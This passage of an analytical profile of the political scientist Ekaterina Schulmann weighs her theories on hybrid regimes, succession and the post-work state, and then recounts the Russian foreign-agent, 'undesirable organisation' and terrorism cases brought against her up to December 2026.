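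Her other answer is that rulers blunder. She cites a study in which Daniel Treisman examined 201 cases of democratization between 1800 and 2015. Governments deliberately gave up some power in only 4% of cases, and members of the elite made a pact in 16–19%. In 64–67%, democracy came about by mistake. The most common mistake, in 24–29% of all cases, was to call an election or referendum that the regime expected to win. Other rulers provoked an uprising with too much repression, or failed to compromise or crack down in time. In 6–9% they started a war and lost it.

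The numbers are interesting, but the study includes only countries that became democracies, so it can't show how often a regime makes the same mistakes and stays in power. Readers would need to know that to judge Russia's chances.

Schulmann's remarks on coups have a similar weakness. In *Dictatorship 101*, she wrote that failed coups lead to democratization more often than successful ones, because a ruler facing a real split in the elite needs help from the rest of society. Her example was Turkey, where a coup had failed two months earlier. President Erdoğan did get that help, but he then purged the civil service and the courts and won a referendum that expanded his powers. Turkey is only one case, so it doesn't refute the general tendency.

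Schulmann's 2017 column also describes a regime in "calorie-conservation mode", concerned with survival rather than expansion. She allows for "random aggressive actions" that insiders would see as defensive. But Russia tried to conquer Ukraine, the second-largest country in Europe, a little over four years later, which is hard to reconcile with a regime saving its strength.

### The critics

In 2017 the political scientist Vyacheslav Danilov complained of numerous factual errors in a lecture Schulmann gave for the website Open University. He didn't deny her "explosive popularity", and he called her a bright speaker who made politics understandable and interesting to the general public. Her handling of Levitsky and Way suggests that his complaint had some merit. Such mistakes matter more in a popular account than in a journal article, because few of her readers and listeners will check the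 original.

Most of her critics disputed the hybrid-regime argument itself. Grigory Golosov, a political scientist who studies parties and elections, criticised Schulmann in 2017, when Russian political scientists were publicly debating whether democracy could develop from the country's existing institutions. Events since then have supported those who doubted that it could.

Irina Pavlova, a Russian historian living in the United States, made a broader attack, which Goble also summarises. She argued that words such as "elections", "law" and "multi-party system" mean something different in Russia, so Western theories built on them don't apply. This objection is weak, since a hybrid regime is by definition one whose elections and parties are not what they seem.

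Pavlova's objection to the politics of the argument was stronger. If Russia was going to evolve on its own, people could sit and wait, which she thought suited the authorities very well. Schulmann hadn't quite told people to wait; she advised them to stay within the law and to work even with civic groups the government had set up, because joint activity puts pressure on the state. She later took her own advice by joining the Human Rights Council, and her removal from it shows how easily the state could end that kind of pressure.

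Andrei Illarionov, a former economic adviser to Putin, objected to the idea that hybrid regimes can become democracies by democratic means. Schulmann had listed 11 countries that might do so, including Russia, Venezuela, Turkey, Tunisia, Malaysia and Mexico, according to Goble (2017) in *Hybrid Regimes Don’t Become Democracies Because They Exploit Democratic Procedures, Illarionov Says*.

The countries on the list have since had different outcomes. In 2018 Malaysia's ruling coalition lost an election for the first time since independence and handed over power, which is consistent with Schulmann's theory. But Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021, and in 2024 the Venezuelan authorities declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected although the opposition's tally sheets showed that he had lost. Illarionov was wrong if he meant that such a handover never happens, but he was right to doubt that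 one would happen in Russia any time soon.

A more recent complaint comes from Ukraine. IDPO's *Keeping up with Shulman* accuses her of promoting imperial narratives in the West, where she regularly lectures on Russia's past and present. Her columns of 2016 and 2017 give this limited support. Neither *Dictatorship 101* nor the column on accidental democratization mentions Ukraine, although Russia had taken Crimea and was backing a war in the Donbas. That is a serious omission for a writer asking how aggressive the Russian state was likely to be. But it isn't the same as promoting an empire, and *Dictatorship 101* criticises Russia for drawing its post-Soviet neighbours towards authoritarian rule.

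### Who comes after Putin?

The hybrid-regime argument leaves open how such a system replaces its leader. Schulmann (2018) took up this question just after Putin's re-election that March, in *The Russian political system in transition*, a working paper for the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. She wrote that Russia was already entering a transition of power, and that everybody in the elite was preoccupied with it but decision-makers could not discuss it openly. She set out to examine the constitutional rules, the experience of similar regimes, and the advantages and feasibility of each possible way of transferring power.

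In 2018 the constitution allowed a president only two consecutive terms, so Putin would have had to step down in 2024. In 2020 he had it amended so that his previous terms no longer counted towards the limit, which let him run twice more. He won the first of these six-year terms in March 2024 and could stay in office until 2036. Schulmann called the transition inevitable, and it must come at some point, but she was wrong that Russia was already entering it.

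She was right that insiders could not talk about it. When Putin proposed constitutional changes in January 2020, he did not mention resetting the count of his own terms. Valentina Tereshkova, a Duma deputy and former cosmonaut, proposed that in March, at the bill's second reading. The method was familiar from Schulmann's work on the Duma.

### The state after work

In 2016 Schulmann also wrote about automation in *The future of the state and the state of the future*, an essay published in Eurozine. It first appeared in Vedomosti that February, soon after her fellowship at the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna. She asks how a state would govern people who no longer go to work in the twentieth-century sense, and compares two popular forecasts.

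In one scenario, the state shrinks into a service. It automates most of its functions, coordinates citizens who largely govern themselves, and keeps control only of legitimate force, with private military companies and drone operators replacing traditional armies. She gives central heating as an example. In a big Russian city, she says, the heating pipes are the real "vertical of power", the Russian phrase for top-down rule. If every building had its own source of energy, people would need the city authorities less and would think about them differently.

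The other forecast is a "new socialism", in which the state pays people an income simply for being citizens. Robots make rich countries richer but destroy jobs, so the economy comes to need people more as consumers than as workers, and the payments keep them spending. Schulmann correctly told her readers that Finland was not about to pay every citizen €550 a month, despite what Russian news reports had suggested. But she also made the kind of slip Danilov had complained about, writing that every resident of Utrecht had been receiving a basic income since January 2016, when the Dutch city had only planned a trial for some people on welfare.

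She thinks the two forecasts may amount to the same thing, because the centralised state dissolves in both. Power moves down to local communities and up to unions of states, somewhat as it did in late medieval Europe, with its free cities and the Hanseatic League. In this future, people work at home on computers as they once did at spinning wheels, and big armies, state-financed industries and hierarchical bureaucracies lead only to backwardness and defeat. The war in Ukraine has supported her view of drones, but both sides have also needed large armies and a great deal of state-funded arms production.

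The citizens of this future state are as transparent as its government. Video services record them constantly, and they voluntarily share the rest of their lives on social media, where they might soon vote and run for office. In her 2022 interview with the Robert Bosch Academy, Schulmann said the internet had made elites and ordinary people more visible to each other than ever before. She said it had also turned audiences into commentators who would rather take part in decisions than leave them to a representative. She wondered whether electronic direct democracy would repair relations between voters and politicians or give manipulators a new "tyranny of the masses". She also claimed that falling trust in parliaments "universally" lowers turnout, which is too strong, since turnout in the United States in 2020 was the highest in more than a century.

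The essay is most original on Russia, which Schulmann describes as a state that became post-work without the technology. The state shares out oil and gas income among pensioners, state employees and many inspectors and guards. It doesn't need most of these people's labour, so it asks for their loyalty, in the form of passivity. She feared that when the world lost interest in Russian fuel and metals, this would turn "a rich autocracy into a poor autocracy" with the same basic character, and that countries left behind could become zones of violence. This forecast was much darker than the one in her columns on hybrid regimes. She was right to worry about violence, but it came while Russia was still earning plenty from oil and gas.

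## What has happened to Schulmann since leaving Russia in 2022?

On 12 April 2022 Schulmann announced that she had left for Germany to take up a fellowship from the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, but said she was not moving away for good. Three days later the Justice Ministry added her to its register of foreign agents, and she concluded that she could not go back. She said it was practically impossible for a foreign agent in Russia to teach or appear in public, which were her job.

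### What foreign agent status means

The Justice Ministry assigns foreign agent status itself, without going to court. In April 2022 it still had to cite foreign funding. According to OVD-Info (2025), it claimed that Schulmann had received "indirect foreign funding" through two Russian organisations, Echo of Moscow and Shaninka. By that reasoning, the ministry could list almost anybody who worked for a private university with foreign partners. Echo was an even odder choice because its parent company was state-owned. The ministry no longer has to show foreign funding, because a law that took effect in December 2022 made "foreign influence" sufficient.

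Foreign agents must put a notice about their status on everything they publish, including social media posts, and regularly report to the ministry on their activities and finances. They may not hold public office, teach minors, teach at state institutions such as RANEPA, organise public events or receive state funding. In 2024 the Duma also banned advertising on foreign agents' channels, which affects anyone with a large YouTube audience in Russia, and barred foreign agents from standing for election. Since September 2025 they have also been barred from educational work such as public lectures.

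Someone who breaks these rules first pays a fine. Breaking them again after a fine can be a crime under Article 330.1 of the Criminal Code, punishable by up to two years in prison.

### Posts abroad

Schulmann's first post in Germany was as a Richard von Weizsäcker Fellow at the Robert Bosch Academy in Berlin. The Academy's profile lists April 2022 as both the start and end of her stay. That must be an error, because in her interview for the Academy she looked back on several months of wartime legislation. The Carnegie Endowment biography puts the fellowship before her present job at Carnegie, though some accounts still call her a current fellow.

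The war had upset her original plan for the fellowship. "Muses tend to be silent when cannons are heard," she told the Robert Bosch Academy, but she thought a scholar had a duty to be a witness and, where possible, an analyst. She wanted to keep tracking Russian legislation from abroad because secrecy was closing off other ways of understanding the state. She also wanted to learn how the German parliament works by talking to its members, staff and the scholars who study it. She hoped the comparison might suggest how to stop lawmaking from becoming an imitation of public debate.

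In the same interview she said three things would shape Russian politics: isolation from the West, infighting among the military, secret service and law-enforcement groups, and the effect of a worsening economy on public opinion and protest. She also said Russia's borders would probably change. That September, Russia declared it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, and in June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow in a quarrel with the army's leadership. Her economic forecast was less accurate at first, because heavy military spending helped the Russian economy grow in 2023 and 2024.

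She has since held several other posts, most of them in Berlin or London.

| Institution | Role | Dates | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Academy, Berlin | Research fellow | From April 2022 | No |
| Free University of Berlin | Invited lecturer in political science at the Institute for East European Studies | Since 2022 | Yes |
| Maqsut Narikbayev University, Astana | Associate professor, teaching political science | From January 2023 until 2023 or 2024 | No |
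| Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, Berlin | Nonresident scholar | By March 2025 | Yes |
| Pushkin House, London | Trustee; earlier a member and chair of its book prize jury | Since 2022 | Yes |
| UNESCO Courier | Member of the magazine's editorial board | By July 2022 | Yes |
| Chatham House, London | Associate fellow | By April 2022 | Unclear |

The dates of her job in Astana are the least clear. Carnegie's biography gives 2022–2023, while other accounts give 2023–2024. The Kazakh press announced her appointment in late January 2023, so Carnegie may be giving the academic year. The job has since ended, and the Kazakh news site Orda.kz calls her a former professor in *Former MNU Professor Added to Russia’s List of Terrorists and Extremists*.

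Older biographies of Schulmann list a link to Chatham House, an international affairs think tank, but Carnegie's does not, so that link may have lapsed. Pushkin House, a Russian cultural centre, awards its prize to non-fiction books about Russia and the wider region.

Judging by their titles, none of her current posts is a full-time academic job like the ones she left in Moscow. Her Carnegie post has caused her the most legal trouble.

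### How research for Carnegie became an offence

Under the 2015 law on "undesirable" organisations, according to OVD-Info's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the Prosecutor General's Office decides with the Foreign Ministry which foreign and international organisations threaten the constitutional order, the country's defence or state security. Since 2021 it has also been able to list groups that cooperate with listed organisations. Russians may not work for an undesirable organisation or give it money. A 2022 amendment extended the ban to what Russian citizens do abroad, which gave a researcher in Berlin much more to fear.

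Carnegie operated in Moscow from 1994 until its office there closed on the Justice Ministry's orders after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many of its Russia specialists regrouped in Berlin. The ministry declared the organisation a foreign agent in April 2023. Prosecutors declared it undesirable on 1 July 2024, and the decision appeared in the official list on 18 July. The listing gave no reason, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. The Moscow Times has a stake in the subject because the ministry added the newspaper to the same list on the same day, according to RFE/RL.

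Taking part in an undesirable organisation's work is at first an administrative offence, under Article 20.33 of the Code of Administrative Offences. Doing so again after being penalised is a crime under Article 284.1 of the Criminal Code, punishable by up to four years in prison. Prosecutors need to show only that the person took part, not that their research was false, secret or harmful. Commenting on Russian politics for a think tank could therefore be an offence for Schulmann after July 2024, even though the same work was not an offence before then.

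In February 2025 a Moscow court opened an administrative case against her over Carnegie. On 1 April the Meshchansky District Court found her guilty and fined her 10,000 roubles, about $120, according to T-invariant's *Ekaterina Shulman* (2025), an entry in that outlet's record of pressure on academics. Although small, the fine made a criminal case possible.

### The wanted notice

A week before that fine, on 25 March 2025, the independent news outlet Mediazona reported that the police were looking for Schulmann. The Moscow Times' *Russia Issues Arrest Warrant for Political Analyst Yekaterina Schulmann* (2025) called the charges unclear but possibly connected to the Carnegie case. It turned out that investigators had opened a criminal case over her duties as a foreign agent. Courts had already fined her for leaving the required notice off her publications, including 50,000 roubles in 2024.

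On 25 July the Meshchansky court ordered her detention in absentia. Mediazona wrote that nobody had officially told Schulmann or her lawyer about the case. By then her name had disappeared from the Interior Ministry's public database of wanted people, but prosecutors still described her as internationally wanted in December 2026. Their description does not by itself mean that Interpol has circulated a notice.

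Schulmann says she obeys the labelling rule in all her posts to show the public that "these laws are used even against nice people like me" (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Court Orders Pre-Trial Detention*, 2025).

### The Anti-War Committee case

On 14 October 2025 the Federal Security Service (FSB) announced much more serious charges. It accused the former oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky and 22 members of the Russian Anti-War Committee, including Schulmann, of trying to seize power by force and of organising or joining a terrorist group. Prominent émigrés had founded the committee in 2022, and Russia had declared it undesirable in January 2024. The other accused include the former prime minister Mikhail Kasyanov, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov and the economist Sergei Guriev. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2025) notes that the offences can carry life sentences. The FSB also referred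 to "other unidentified persons", so more people could be charged.

According to Meduza's *Russia charges prominent opposition figures with ‘terrorism’ and ‘plotting a coup’* (2025), the FSB said the case began with the Berlin Declaration, a 2023 statement by opposition figures that the agency claimed had called for the "liquidation" of Russia's government. The FSB also cited a platform for dialogue with Russian democrats at the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). It alleged that Khodorkovsky had presented this platform to Western governments as a constituent assembly for a transitional period. It also accused him and other committee members of financing Ukrainian armed units that Russia classes as terrorist, and of recruiting people for them.

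The first two items are a political statement and a discussion forum, neither of which is a means of seizing a country by force. Financing and recruiting fighters could be, but the FSB made that accusation against the committee's members in general. In Meduza's account, the FSB does not attribute any particular act to Schulmann.

Amnesty called the charges absurd and demanded that Russia drop them. It also warned that people inside Russia who stayed in contact with the committee, including colleagues and relatives of its members, now risked searches, arrest and long prison sentences. That risk may be the case's main practical effect, since the accused are abroad. PACE's president, Theodoros Rousopoulos, described the charges in PACE's *Putin regime’s charges against Russian democratic forces* as a direct response to the new platform. He was defending his own institution's project, but the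 FSB had named that project in its announcement, so he was probably at least partly right.

Russia's Supreme Court declared the committee a terrorist organisation on 2 March 2026, more than four months after the FSB opened its terrorism case. State media reports on Schulmann's legal position in early December mention no verdict against her in that case.

### The list of "terrorists and extremists"

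On 13 November 2025, Rosfinmonitoring, the state agency that monitors financial transactions, added Schulmann to its register of "terrorists and extremists", along with the philanthropist Boris Zimin, also a defendant in the committee case. The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Exiled Political Analyst Shulmann* (2025) reports that the register then held more than 17,800 people and over 800 organisations. The authorities can freeze a listed person's bank accounts without a court order.

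Being listed by Rosfinmonitoring can affect people even after they leave Russia. The agency's updates go automatically to companies that compile such information, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained shortly after the agency listed Schulmann. Banks in many countries use commercial databases of this kind to screen customers, and their software may treat a political scientist and a bomber alike, so an entry made in Moscow can cause trouble at a bank in Berlin. Carnegie said the list was growing by 250 to 300 people a month. It was writing partly about its own authors, including Schulmann and the church researcher Ksenia Luchenko, but its point does not depend on whether they deserved to be listed.

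### One year for missing labels

The foreign agent case was the first of the criminal cases to end in a verdict. On 2 March 2026, the day of the Supreme Court's ruling on the committee, a Moscow judge sentenced Schulmann in absentia to one year in prison. The prosecutor had asked for one year and eleven months, close to the maximum.

The charge concerned three posts on Teletype, a blogging platform, and one YouTube video. Prosecutors said none of them carried the proper notice. OVD-Info (2026), citing Mediazona's report of the trial, says the prosecutor named political hatred or enmity as an aggravating motive. Anzhelika Shchedrova, a prosecution witness, testified that she monitored Schulmann's publications, and accused Schulmann of "working against Russia".

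That testimony has little to do with whether four items had labels. The posts themselves should settle the question, but the trial reports do not reproduce them, leaving only the prosecutors' claim and Schulmann's denial. Even if the prosecutors are right, the court sentenced her to a year in prison for omitting a notice whose content nearly all of her audience already knew.

In November 2025, less than four months before Schulmann's sentence, another Moscow court sentenced the journalist and YouTuber Yury Dud to one year and ten months in prison for the same offence. According to Mediazona, as cited in The Moscow Times' *YouTuber Yury Dud Jailed Nearly 2 Years in Absentia* (2025), this was the first time a court had imposed actual prison time for breaking the foreign agent rules.

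She would serve the term only if she returned to Russia or another country handed her over, according to The Moscow Times' *Exiled Political Analyst Yekaterina Schulmann Jailed 1 Year in Absentia* (2026). Germany is very unlikely to extradite her for an offence that does not exist in German law. Kazakhstan, where she recently taught, has closer extradition arrangements with Russia and would be riskier to visit.

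The court also banned her from running websites and online channels for three years, according to the state news site Vesti (2026). The court can do little to enforce the ban against a YouTube channel run from Germany.

### New measures in autumn 2026

On 23 October 2026 the Justice Ministry put Schulmann on a new register of Russians subject to "restrictive measures". She was among the first people on it, along with the businessman Yevgeny Chichvarkin and the politician Leonid Gozman, both of whom are also defendants in the Anti-War Committee case. The one-sentence notice from RIA Novosti (2026) does not specify what the measures are. When the ministry applied the measures to the opera singer Maria Maksakova-Igenbergs a month later, Vesti called them "temporary restrictions", which suggests they have a time limit.

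Ten days after that announcement, on 2 November, a Moscow court fined Schulmann 40,000 roubles for "discrediting" the army, Vedomosti (2026) reported, citing the city courts. Russia created this offence in March 2022, just after the full-scale invasion, and has used it widely against people who criticise the war. Moscow 24 (2026), a city news channel, identified the charge as part 1 of article 20.3.3 of the administrative code. Neither outlet's summary quotes the statement that led to the fine.

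The fine matters mainly because, as with the Carnegie offence, a second offence within a year can lead to a criminal case. For repeated "discrediting", the sentence is up to five years in prison. Schulmann talks about Russian politics in public every week, so investigators could soon find another statement to prosecute.

### The Carnegie case goes to court

On 2 December 2026 the Moscow prosecutor's office announced that it had sent the criminal case over Carnegie to court. The Simonovsky district prosecutors had approved the indictment under part 1 of Article 284.1, and the Tagansky District Court was to try Schulmann in her absence.

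The prosecutors' argument follows the law's two steps. They say that Schulmann, as an expert at Carnegie's Berlin centre, had already received an administrative penalty for taking part in an undesirable organisation. They say she then continued, outside Russia, to take part in Carnegie's events and to record videos about Russia's economy, politics and society, which anyone could watch online. The accounts by RIA Novosti and Vesti repeat the prosecutors' statement and include no reply from Schulmann or a lawyer.

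The basic facts are hardly in dispute. Carnegie names her as a scholar on its website, and the prosecutors say that the videos are public. Her appearances there are ordinary work for a think-tank researcher, and the prosecutors' summary does not claim that she revealed a secret or called for violence. Russia has also prosecuted people with much looser ties to a banned organisation. *Russia Punishes Independent Researcher for Being Cited* (Human Rights Watch, September 2026) describes one such case, that of the researcher Olga Sibireva.

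Investigators also placed Schulmann in absentia under a written undertaking not to leave, although she had left Russia more than four years earlier. The measure is normally a mild alternative to jail for suspects awaiting trial.

Some Russian reports miscounted the criminal cases against Schulmann. Vedomosti reported on 2 December that the authorities had opened a "second" case, the Carnegie case, although it was already on its way to trial. That count includes the earlier foreign agent case but omits the FSB's case of October 2025, which OVD-Info's profile of Schulmann lists, so the Carnegie case is at least the third. The omitted case carries by far the heaviest possible sentence.
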